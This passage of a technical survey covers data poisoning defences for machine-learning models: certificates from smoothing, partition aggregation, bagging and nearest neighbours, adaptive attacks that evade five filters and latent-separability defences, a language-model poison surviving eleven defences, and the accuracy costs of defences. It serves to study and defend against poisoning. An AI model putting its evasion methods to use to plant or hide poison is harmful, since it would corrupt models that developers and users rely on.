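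Rosenfeld and colleagues use least-squares regression on fixed features, which removes the need to train the copies. The score for a test example is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. The vote therefore depends on the probability that this sum of independent random labels falls on the wrong side of one half. A Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the probability of an extreme total, gives a safe value for this probability without any sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote but takes more computation.

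Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers a given number of alterations. It assumes that the attacker can make that many alterations for each test example separately. With 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips (ρ = 1.3%). The same number of flips was enough to change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips (ρ = 0.35%) and, up to 427 flips, stayed above the 10% expected from guessing.

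The features have to come from a source that the flipped labels cannot influence. For the dogs and fish, they came from a network trained on ImageNet without any dog or fish images, and for CIFAR-10 from a network trained without labels.

### Adding noise to the inputs

Smoothing can also cover altered images. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to every training image, train a model on the noisy set, and repeat this to obtain an ensemble that votes. If δᵢ is the trigger pattern added to image i, the certificate holds when

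√(Σ ‖δᵢ‖²) < R

where the radius R depends on the noise level and the margin of the vote. The sum runs over all poisoned images, so the attacker can alter a few images strongly or many slightly. With R = 2, the certificate covers fewer than 400 triggers of length 0.1 but fewer than four triggers of length 1, and turning a single pixel from black to white already has length 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, criticise the method because 2 was the largest radius it reported for 13,007 MNIST images.

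The certificate guarantees the same answer with and without the trigger patterns in the training set, but any changed labels stay in both versions. It therefore shows that the trigger adds nothing to the effect of the wrong labels, but it doesn't protect against the labels themselves. The ensemble also takes a lot of computation, because each model trains on the whole dataset. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Weber and colleagues found an exact method that needs no sampling.

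### Splitting the data instead of adding noise

Levine and Feizi obtain a certificate without noise. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation, uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of k groups, trains a separate network on each group and takes the networks' most common answer. The hash depends only on the example (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so adding an example never moves another to a different group. Training has to be repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

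When each network trains on a separate group of images, adding or removing one image can affect only one network. Suppose 50 networks vote and "airplane" beats "frog" by 32 votes to 10. At worst, each affected network switches from "airplane" to "frog", which narrows the lead by two. After ten additions the vote is at worst 22 to 20, so "airplane" still wins. Altering an existing image counts as a removal and an addition, because the changed image may land in another group, so the same result is guaranteed against only five alterations.

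If the attacker can change only labels, each network can also learn from all the images without their labels, and a flipped label affects one network instead of two. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of changes for which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Dataset | Attacker's changes | Networks | Clean accuracy (%) | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
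| MNIST | add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 |
| MNIST | flip labels | 3,000 | 93.9 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | add or remove images | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | add or remove images | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | flip labels | 50 | 90.9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | flip labels | 1,000 | 89.0 | 392 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of networks, so large certificates require many small groups. Small groups are enough for digits, which a network can learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, with 50 groups, each network trains on about 1,000 images and reaches 56% accuracy. Using 250 groups lowers the values in both columns. Nine added images are 0.02% of the training set, whereas most of the clean-label attacks in the previous sections used 500.

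Label flips are much easier to certify against because the images can be trusted, so the features can come from all of them. The certified 392 flips on CIFAR-10 are more than twice the number Rosenfeld and colleagues achieved. For telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, a special version certified every correctly classified image (95.5%) against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Presumably these two digits separate so well without labels that labels are needed only to name the two groups.

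### Bagging

Bagging is an older voting method that trains each model on a small random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) showed that bagging also has a certificate. If an attacker alters 100 of MNIST's 60,000 images and each model trains on 100 draws, the probability that a sample contains no altered image is (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or 84.6%. Poison can therefore change at most 15.4% of the votes. The attack cannot change the prediction if the winning class leads by more than twice that, about 31 percentage points.

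Jia, Cao and Gong proved that this threshold is the best possible without assumptions about how the models learn. Computing the true vote shares would require training a model on every possible sample, so they estimated the shares from 1,000 models, which left a 0.1% chance that some certificate was wrong. When each model was trained on 100 draws, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% at 100 alterations.

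They also compared bagging with noise-based methods on the digits 1 and 7. At 50 alterations, certified accuracy was 96.95% with bagging and zero with both DP-SGD and smoothing over inputs and labels. DP-SGD did so badly because, at the ε of 0.3 they used, differential privacy allows 50 alterations to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e¹⁵, or more than three million. These figures compare what can be proved about each method, and DP-SGD might still have resisted an actual attack with 50 poisons.

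### The certificate built into nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test example by a vote among the k closest training examples. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this vote itself provides a robustness certificate.

Suppose k = 100, with 70 votes for "airplane", 20 for "frog" and 10 for other classes. The most an attacker can do with one altered example is replace an airplane neighbour with a frog. After 24 such changes, "airplane" still wins by 46 to 44, and the 25th produces a tie. In general, if the two leading classes have s₁ and s₂ votes, the answer withstands

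⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1

alterations, or sometimes one more, depending on how the classifier breaks ties. Partition aggregation with the same lead of 50 votes would withstand only about half as many, because an altered example can affect two networks.

This certificate does not apply to the deep k-NN filter, because the vote count does not bound how much the poisoned examples left in the data affect the network trained afterwards.

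A variant that counts all neighbours within a fixed radius, instead of the nearest k, can certify several test examples together. Removing an airplane neighbour, for example, hurts only test examples that the classifier labels "airplane", so an attacker with a limited budget may be able to change either of two answers but not both. At 1,000 alterations on MNIST, this joint calculation raised certified accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, to a level 22.9 points above bagging and 40.8 points above partition aggregation. The comparison with partition aggregation is one-sided, because that method cannot certify anything against more than about 625 alterations with the 2,500 networks used here.

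The attacker must also be unable to change how distances are measured. Jia, Liu and colleagues mostly used hand-designed features based on the edges in an image, since a pretrained network might be poisoned. Replacing these features with those of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43 points at 500 alterations (ρ = 1%). That is as much poison as most of the clean-label attacks use, but the guarantee holds only if CLIP is clean.

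### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the strongest recent certificates also rely on pretrained models. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts models that combine language with images or graphs to new classes, using a few labelled examples. On Tiered-ImageNet, a dataset for this kind of task, it reports a certified accuracy of 92%, which is 39% better than partition aggregation. On another image dataset, with a poisoning budget of 4 shared across all test examples, a version of the method reached 94%, compared with 37% for an earlier certified method. These figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, where the models learned from tens of thousands of examples.

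*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) removes partition aggregation's pessimistic assumption that one flipped label is enough to change a network's vote. If an attacker has to change six votes and each network withstands nine flips, the attack requires 60 flips instead of six. The paper gives an efficient way to calculate exactly how many flips a sufficiently wide network withstands. This is compatible with the NP-completeness result of Gupta and colleagues because they allow for any linear classifier, while here the defender knows exactly how the network trains. With robust networks, a few large groups gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. In some cases, splitting the data hid how robust the chosen type of network was by itself. The method does not yet cover networks of ordinary width.

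Splitting is especially harmful when examples depend on one another. In a citation network, each paper is an example and its links help to classify it, but dividing the data cuts many of those links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that splitting one such network into 100 groups reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. The paper's method, which includes predicting links, generally restored clean accuracy to between 70% and 80% and also raised certified accuracy. On smaller datasets, however, when the attacker could change both labels and links, the method could certify almost nothing against even one altered label or link.

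## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Apart from certificates, almost all the results so far come from attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind. For example, the feature-collision attacks that the deep k-NN filter stopped were not designed to get past a neighbour vote. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, can succeed where earlier attacks failed.

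Most experience with adaptive attacks comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered test inputs that fool a finished model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that nobody can automate such tests, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

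### What a fair test requires

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends that defenders start with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. For poisoning, this should include ρ and any limit on pixel changes. An attack counts as breaking the defence only if it stays within those limits. Defenders should assume that the attacker knows the whole algorithm, as in cryptography, where only the key is secret. They may still use fresh random numbers if the attacker knows their distribution. The paper calls a defence's success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", because attackers tuned them against older defences.

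Averages can hide weaknesses too. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests trying several attacks on each image and counting the most damaging one. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, the defence fails on every image.

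Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object to averaging attack success rates over randomly chosen targets. An average of 20% could mean that every target is at some risk, or that attacks almost always succeed against a fifth of them. Xu and colleagues can tell easy targets from hard ones using only a model trained on clean data. They suggest that defenders find the most vulnerable examples in advance and protect those specifically.

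Adaptive tests are slow for poisoning because the attacker has to predict how training will respond to each change. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, needed about an hour to prepare one set of poisoned images and another half hour to train a network on it. Linear models are much faster, and the most thorough adaptive test of filters used them.

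### Five filters against one attacker

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks on overall accuracy that get past five filters at once. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender will use. Each filter discards the 5% of each class with the highest score on one of these measures:

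- distance from the centre of the class;
- distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres;
- loss under a model trained on all the data;
- distance to the fifth nearest neighbour;
- distance from the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data.

Two of these are simpler versions of methods in earlier sections. The loss filter resembles ITLM but selects examples only once. The neighbour filter resembles the deep k-NN filter but looks for isolated examples instead of comparing labels.

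The table shows test error for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with as wide a margin as it can. The attacker added poisons equal to 3% of the clean data (ρ = 2.9%). The last column gives the error under whichever filter limited the damage most.

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Error without poison (%) | Error with poison and filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
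| Enron (spam or legitimate email) | 4,137 | 2.9 | 23.7 |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| Dogs and fish (network features) | 1,800 | 1.3 | 8 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.7 | almost unchanged |

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could evade the five filters, so testing with only those attacks would have made all the filters look safe.

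### Poisons that support one another

A filter that looks for isolated examples can miss poisons that are grouped together. If the attacker puts six poisons in the same place, each one's fifth nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so all six pass no matter how far they are from the clean data. Poisons with the same label can also pass a label vote, because they count as one another's neighbours. Grouping also helps against the loss filter, because a model that fits one poison in the group fits them all.

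Koh and colleagues prove that grouping poisoned points together need not weaken the attack. Suppose a filter accepts points in a fixed convex region for each class, so the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside the region. If the model is a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, the attacker can then use copies of just two poisoned points, one per class, to produce any parameters that many different points could produce. Deleting duplicates is a weak defence because the attacker could hide the copies by adding small random differences.

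A larger neighbourhood might help. On the Enron data, the attacker added about 124 emails, so a poison's fifth nearest neighbour could easily be another poison, but its 200th could not. Peri and colleagues advise setting k above twice the number of poisons for the same reason. However, the defender has to guess that number, and the attacker can respond by moving the poisons closer to clean examples.

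### Poisons that the model fits well

Grouping poisons together does not get them past a filter based on class centres. If poisons make up 3% of a class and all lie within a distance r of the clean centre, they move the centre by at most 0.03r. Koh and colleagues therefore looked for the most harmful poisons that such a filter would still accept. The filter limited the damage, because without it poisons could lie arbitrarily far away, but on Enron and IMDB an attack within the accepted region was still very effective.

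The loss filter relies on the model fitting poisons badly, but it measures loss after the model has trained on them. Koh and colleagues' attacker chooses a target model that has a high test error but still fits most of the clean training data, then uses only poisons that have a low loss under that model. If training ends near the target model, the poisons look normal and some clean examples look suspicious. An older attack without the low-loss restriction raised the Enron error to only 10.0% against the loss filter.

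Trimming failed in the same way in the small regression with the bad point at x = 10. ITLM's repeated rounds would not obviously help, because the first round would keep the poisoned points.

The loss filter was nevertheless the hardest to evade when the attacker misjudged the training procedure. If the defender made only one pass over the data, or used a different loss function, this filter greatly reduced the damage, while the attacks stayed effective against the other four. An attacker who is unsure of the procedure can compensate by choosing poisons with an even lower loss. A stronger penalty on large parameters did not protect the model. It generally increased the error under the class-centre filter, because a more restricted model is less able to fit both the poison and the clean data.

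These results do not transfer directly to deep networks. Koh and colleagues' method relies on training that finds the global minimum, and they note that poison prepared for one random starting point of a neural network may fail for another. Their poisons also have to evade only automatic filters, so a person might notice them.

Some defences assume that poison stands out in a network's feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that this held for a wide range of existing backdoors. They then designed backdoors that weaken the link between trigger and label during training, so that poisoned images no longer separate from clean ones. Several defences that rely on this separation performed poorly against these backdoors.

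*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar outcome for malware detectors. Its poisoned files are valid programs that stay close to normal ones in feature space. Filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class gave only limited protection, as did partition aggregation with five groups. The attack is consistent with the certificate for partition aggregation, because five voting networks can guarantee a result against at most two added files.

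### Can an attacker adapt to random noise?

Liu and colleagues argue that the fresh random part of friendly noise makes it impractical for an attacker to adapt. If each pixel value can go up or down by a fixed amount, an image with p values has 2ᵖ possible noise patterns, or 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

In a test of this claim, the attacker behind the Sleeper Agent backdoor added sampled noise while preparing the poison, just as the attack already samples random crops and flips. The table gives attack success rates in per cent over 24 poisoned datasets.

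| Noise the attacker prepared for | Without defence | With friendly and random noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 ± 7.6 | 21.5 ± 8.4 |
| Random noise | 80.3 ± 8.1 | 31.1 ± 9.5 |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.1 ± 8.3 | 30.5 ± 9.4 |

The results do not justify Liu and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot succeed. They base it on the results under defence lying within one another's error margins, which equal the standard errors of success rates measured over 24 independent trials. On that basis, the increase from 21.5% to 31.1% has a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to +34 percentage points. The experiment is compatible both with no effect and with an adaptive attack that more than doubles the success rate.

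The argument from the number of patterns is also weak. An attacker does not have to try every pattern, because they can estimate a poison's average effect from a sample. Training also relies on sampling to handle the same random noise. The precision of the attacker's estimate depends on how many patterns they sample and how much the effects vary, not on how many patterns exist. An estimate from 100 samples has a tenth of the random error of an estimate from one.

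Noise can still weaken the best available attack, and the adapted attacks remained far less successful than the 80% they achieved without a defence. But Liu and colleagues only added noise to an existing attack and did not seriously search for the defence's weak points. Two years later, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin still listed adaptive attacks on friendly noise as future work. Even fixed gradient-matching attacks succeeded 8% of the time in their test of 100 targets, compared with none of 20 in Liu and colleagues' test.

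### When a defence does harm

An attacker who wants to avoid notice may not need to know the defence. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data to attack an unprotected regression model, balancing the damage the data did against its distance from clean data. They then tested the poisoned data on TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, using datasets on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use.

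The defences often worked when there was little poison, but did worse as the share of poisoned data grew. When the attacker gave priority to staying hidden, most defences left the model less accurate than it would have been without them. In one artificial example, TRIM discarded several clean points and none of the poisoned ones. Overall, the defences were weaker still for neural networks on the loan data.

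In another artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at about ρ = 24%, although the researchers had given it the number of poisoned points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that enough poison shifts the model so far that clean points have errors at least as large as those of poisoned points.

The paper's own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects points outside a band around them. Poison that conflicts with clean data widens the band, so the defence is less likely to reject clean points. BayesClean does not need to know ρ, and it did better than most alternatives when ρ exceeded 20 to 30%. But the tests used the same general attack, so its resistance to an attacker who knows about the band remains unknown.

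### Combining defences

Defenders can make adaptation harder by combining methods that depend on different assumptions. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) combines two defences for models that summarise text, and tests them with ρ = 10% across nine models and six datasets. One filters training examples by their influence on the model, and the other audits the finished model for fragility. When the attacker spread the poison evenly across levels of influence, the filter found 73.8% of it, down from 90.4%, but the audit still detected every poisoned model.

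The audit score of 8.1 was only slightly above the alarm threshold of 7.5. The result shows only that evading one method did not evade the other. A harder test would search for poison that keeps both scores low at once, as Koh and colleagues did with their five filters.

Filtering can fail even when the defender knows the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a language-model poison survived eleven defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The paper recommends also inspecting the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

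### A small trusted dataset

Trusted examples give the defender a reference that the attacker has not influenced. Koh and colleagues describe a neighbour filter that measures distances only to trusted examples, so poisoned examples can no longer make each other look normal. Another method trains a model on the trusted data, then adds one untrusted example at a time and rejects any that change the model too much.

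In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' regression tests, a method called DUTI looked for training examples with a large influence on errors in a small trusted set. It performed well on most datasets but poorly on house prices. Nobody has established how much trusted data is enough. A small set may not represent unusual clean examples, which the defender would then reject, while a large one could be enough to train the model without the untrusted data. Clean-label poison could also get into the trusted set if people check it only by eye.

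Xu and colleagues point out that targeted attacks do not show in a model's overall behaviour, so measuring errors on trusted data is a poor way to detect them. Trusted data is more useful here for comparison with training examples, as in SAGE, than for testing the finished model.

### Certificates as a reply to adaptive attacks

A certificate also holds against adaptive attacks, and Koh and colleagues regard such a proof as the best standard for a defence. An earlier certificate by the same three researchers showed that the two class-centre filters were enough to protect the models for dogs and fish and for the digits 1 and 7 at low ρ. It gave no such guarantee for the models trained on Enron and IMDB, the two datasets where the later attacks did the most damage.

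Koh and colleagues also explain why 3% poison can add more than 20 percentage points to the error. Ordinary training minimises a loss that has no upper limit, so a few poisoned examples that the model fits badly can outweigh many clean ones. If training could directly minimise the number of wrong answers, 3% poison could add only about 3.1 percentage points to the error on the training data. But minimising wrong answers directly is computationally hard, and training with a bounded loss instead might get stuck at a poor local minimum.

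Certificates for deep networks are still far from matching what attackers can do. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin say that real attacks using adversarial examples can come within a few percentage points of the worst case a certificate allows, but that their diffusion-based purifier stops clean-label poisoning even at strengths where it can certify nothing. Either the certificate is too cautious or current poisoning attacks are weaker than they could be. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin think the attacks are weak, because a purifier with a guarantee for pixel changes of about 2 levels stops most attacks that may change pixels by 16.

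## What do these defences cost in clean accuracy?

Most defences lower accuracy on ordinary data, even when there is no poison to remove. According to Geiping and colleagues, filters lower it because they leave fewer examples to learn from, and robust training lowers it because it departs from standard methods that developers have tuned for accuracy. Defences also add training time, and one can take seven times as long to train as another with the same accuracy.

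### Discarded examples, blurred signals and longer training

Losing training examples at random lowers accuracy surprisingly little. A network that Shen and Sanghavi trained on all of CIFAR-10 with correct labels reached 92.4% accuracy. Training on a random 90% of the images gave 91.7%, 60% gave 90.1%, and 30% gave 85.8%.

Adding noise keeps every example in the training set but makes each one less informative. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise strong enough to stop gradient matching by itself lowered accuracy by four points. DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients instead, lowered it by nearly 18 points. Geiping and colleagues call differential privacy an extreme and general definition of robustness. It limits the effect of any change to an example, even replacing it with a completely different picture and label, whereas a clean-label attacker can only shift pixels by a few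 levels. DP-SGD therefore loses accuracy by protecting against many changes that this attacker cannot make.

ITLM takes longer to train because it restarts the network in every round. With 30% wrong labels, it runs four shorter rounds and then four full rounds on 65% of CIFAR-10. The full rounds alone take about as much computation as 2.6 ordinary training runs. A deep k-NN filter has to train one network to find the neighbours and another on the filtered data. Training on freshly made poison takes longer because it runs a small attack on every batch.

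### Trimming too much

A trimming defence discards clean examples whenever the fraction it keeps, α, is below the true clean fraction, α*. Shen and Sanghavi measured this effect using a 5% sample of MNIST, about 3,000 digits, with systematic label errors. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Correct labels (α*) | All examples | α 5 points below α* | 10 points below | 15 points below | Only the clean examples |
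|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| 70% | 80.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| 80% | 89.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| 90% | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 |

With 90% of the labels correct, accuracy was 92.7% when α was 5 points below α* and 90.6% when it was 15 points below. The 15-point setting gave lower accuracy than training on all the data, including the mislabelled examples.

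The number of lost examples explains little of this. At 15 points below α*, ITLM still trained on 75% of the data. A network trained on a random 70%, all correctly labelled, reached 92.8%, which is 2.2 points higher. Most of the difference must come from which examples ITLM drops. Once the wrong labels are gone, the examples with the highest loss are digits that are hard to classify, such as a 7 that looks like a 1, and these are the most useful for training. Some wrong labels may also have remained, but trimming more should leave fewer of them.

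A wider safety margin helped only when many labels were wrong. With 60% or 70% of labels correct, setting α ten points below α* was slightly better than setting it five points below, presumably because it removed more wrong labels. With 80% or 90% correct, it was worse.

The margin's size relative to α* also matters. With 70% random errors, α* is 30%, so a 15-point margin discards at least half of the clean examples and leaves about 450 digits. Accuracy with this margin was 68.0%, compared with 80.9% for a network trained on all the data.

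### Choosing the kept fraction without knowing ρ

A defender rarely knows α*. Shen and Sanghavi suggest cross-validation, which means training with several values of α and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The held-out labels usually contain the same errors as the training labels, but this need not spoil the comparison. Suppose there are ten classes, the errors are random, and a model has true accuracy a. If its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, it agrees with a share

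a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ/9

of the held-out labels. At ρ = 30%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 63.3% and one with 80% scores 56.7%. Both scores are far too low, but they are in the right order.

Cross-validation can rank values of α in the wrong order when the errors in the held-out labels follow a pattern that a model can learn. If 0.5% of the held-out images carry a backdoor trigger and the attacker's label, a backdoored model predicts that label for all of them, and each prediction counts as correct. The model can then score half a percentage point higher than an equally good model without the backdoor, so cross-validation would favour a value of α that keeps the poison.

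The ADAPT algorithm in *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (2020) trims without a preset fraction of points to keep. It fits all the data, sets a threshold somewhat below the largest residual, and lowers the threshold as it trims. In the earlier regression with a bad point at x = 5, the first fit leaves a residual of 5.45 at the bad point and at most 3.64 at the clean ones. A threshold of 4.9, 90% of the largest residual, removes only the bad point, and the next fit is exact. The defender still has to decide when to stop. If clean measurements have normal noise of a known size, about 99% of them lie within 2.58 standard deviations of the true value, which is a natural threshold to stop at. The defender then needs to know the size of the noise instead of ρ. ADAPT does not help against leverage, because with the bad point at x = 10 the largest residual belongs to a clean point.

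*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) also gives a general method from statistics. It converts any robust estimation algorithm that needs a tight upper limit on ρ into one that needs no such limit and is essentially as accurate. The method works by reducing the problem to a simple geometric puzzle.

To see why this is possible, suppose a defender runs an algorithm with several guesses for ρ. Each run gives an interval that contains the true value of the estimated quantity unless the guess was too low. A guess of 5% gives 2.5 ± 0.5, a guess of 10% gives 5 ± 1 and a guess of 20% gives 5.5 ± 2. The intervals from all guesses that are high enough contain the true value, so they must overlap. The interval for 5% overlaps neither of the others, so that guess was too low, and the defender can use 10%. If a guess that is too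 low passes this test, its interval overlaps a correct one, so the estimate cannot be far off.

For some problems, such as estimating a mean, a rough guess of the contamination level is enough. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) analyses a trimmed mean that uses half of the sample to set its cut-offs and the other half to compute the average. Its error is of the best possible order.

Neither result can be used to set α for a deep network, because nobody has a reliable formula for a network's error at a given ρ. A defender can instead use cross-validation, or estimate ρ from the losses, as in DivideMix, or from how often neighbouring labels agree, as in XMix. A defender who has to guess can use the MNIST table as a rough guide. Setting α ten points too low reduced accuracy by about two points when the data were mostly clean, but did not reduce it otherwise.

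### Comparisons from 2022

Liu and colleagues compared defences on the same attacks and hardware. The first table covers their gradient-matching test on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 75% of the time and clean accuracy was 93.5%. Adversarial training trains the network on examples that fool it in its current state. Activation clustering discards images whose activations in the network form a suspicious group.

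| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Training time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated poison, 25% of each batch | 15 | 93.3 | 2:39 |
| Generated poison, 50% | 10 | 92.8 | 3:41 |
| Generated poison, 75% | 0 | 91.3 | 4:30 |
| Adversarial training | 60 | 92.0 | 2:37 |
| Activation clustering | 45 | 87.7 | 1:01 |
| DP-SGD | 5 | 75.7 | 0:38 |
| EPIC | 0 | 90.0 | 0:48 |
| Friendly noise only | 10 | 91.7 | 0:37 |
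| Friendly and Bernoulli noise (±16 at random) | 0 | 91.5 | 0:37 |

Friendly noise combined with Bernoulli noise stopped every attack, as did the strongest version of training on generated poison. Liu and colleagues present the 0.2-point difference in accuracy as an improvement, but it is smaller than the margin of error they give for their own method (0.3 points). Friendly noise is clearly faster, taking 37 minutes against four and a half hours, but the 37 minutes exclude the search for good settings. They tried eight combinations of settings for the friendly noise, and eight full training runs would take nearly five hours.

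Preventing the last successful attacks reduced accuracy the most. With generated poison in a quarter of each batch, attack success fell from 75% to 15% and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Reducing attack success from 15% to zero lowered accuracy by another two points. Later defences have not clearly reduced this loss. PureVQ-GAN, an image purifier tested in 2025, also stopped gradient matching and lost two points of accuracy.

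The next table gives the results for Sleeper Agent, averaged over 24 poisoned datasets and sorted by clean accuracy. STRIP flags images whose predicted class stays the same when they are blended with clean ones.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 85.1 | 92.3 |
| STRIP | 62.7 | 92.2 |
| None | 83.5 | 91.6 |
| Strong augmentation | 69.8 | 91.3 |
| Friendly and uniform noise | 34.5 | 90.4 |
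| Spectral signatures | 37.2 | 89.9 |
| Friendly and Gaussian noise | 23.0 | 89.9 |
| Friendly and Bernoulli noise | 21.5 | 89.8 |
| EPIC, a tenth of the data as medoids | 23.9 | 89.6 |
| EPIC, a fifth of the data as medoids | 9.1 | 86.2 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 67.2 | 81.3 |
| Activation clustering | 15.2 | 72.4 |
| DP-SGD | 13.1 | 70.0 |

No method combined a low attack success rate with full accuracy. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against every defence that stayed within a point of the undefended network's accuracy. Friendly noise with Bernoulli noise lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and attack success by 62 points. EPIC with more medoids lowered accuracy by a further 3.6 points and attack success by another 12, and was the only method to bring attack success below 10%.

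A large loss of accuracy did not guarantee protection either. Anti-Backdoor Learning lost ten points of accuracy, and two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded. In its own tests against visible triggers, it had lost no accuracy on average. It relies on the network learning the poisoned examples first, which probably does not happen with Sleeper Agent's small pixel changes. DP-SGD and activation clustering lost more accuracy and stopped fewer attacks than EPIC with more medoids.

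### Rare examples that look like poison

The comparisons above give only average accuracy, which can hide a large drop on a small group. Suppose a training set has 9,500 clean examples, 500 of them from a small group, and 500 poisoned ones. A defender drops the 1,000 examples with the highest losses, which include all the poison and 500 clean examples. If those clean examples were a random sample, about 26 would come from the small group. But if the network fits that group worst, the defender could drop the whole group. If accuracy on the group then fell from 80% to 50%, average accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points.

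Researchers often use high loss to find neglected groups. For example, if most training pictures of cows show them in fields, a network may learn to associate grass with cows. It will then misclassify a correctly labelled cow on a beach, with a high loss. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) argues that misclassified examples with very high losses probably belong to such a minority. To make the classifier less biased, its method selects equal numbers of these and of correctly classified, low-loss examples. Choosing examples by loss worked better than choosing them at random, which supports the link between loss and group. Trimming would delete the high-loss minority examples that this method depends on.

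*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) raises the same concern about ITLM and finds that using it alone can make biased data worse. In the paper's example, the positive examples of one group have the highest losses, so trimming discards those most. The same might happen with loan records. If a model wrongly predicts that applicants from one group will default, the members who repaid have the highest losses, and removing them reinforces the error in the next round. The paper proposes choosing clean examples and balancing the groups in a single optimisation, which requires knowing each example's group.

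Neighbour filters put small classes at risk for a different reason. At k = 100, a similar class with 50 images can easily outvote a class with only 10, and the filter then drops the whole small class unless the defender first repeats its images, as Peri and colleagues do. EPIC drops examples whose gradients resemble no others, so it may also drop a genuine example that is the only one of its kind.

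Clipping gradients, as DP-SGD does, should reduce the influence of rare examples without removing them. Suppose 900 common examples have gradients of length 1, and 100 rare ones, which the network fits badly, have gradients of length 5. The rare examples account for 36% of the total gradient length before clipping and 10% after clipping to length 1. The added noise then makes their remaining signal harder to learn, because fewer examples share it.

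### The best threshold and what it still loses

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates how much performance a model must lose when rare, extreme examples carry part of the signal. It measures the harm as excess risk, the increase in average loss on clean data that poisoning causes.

In the simplest case, a small amount of poison does very little harm. Suppose the clean values have a mean of 0 and an attacker replaces a share ρ of them with 10. The estimated mean moves by 10ρ and the average squared loss on clean data rises by 100ρ², so a tenth as much poison does a hundredth as much harm. Halder and colleagues prove that excess risk is generally proportional to ρ² when the training loss is smooth, changes smoothly with ρ and has a well-defined minimum on clean data.

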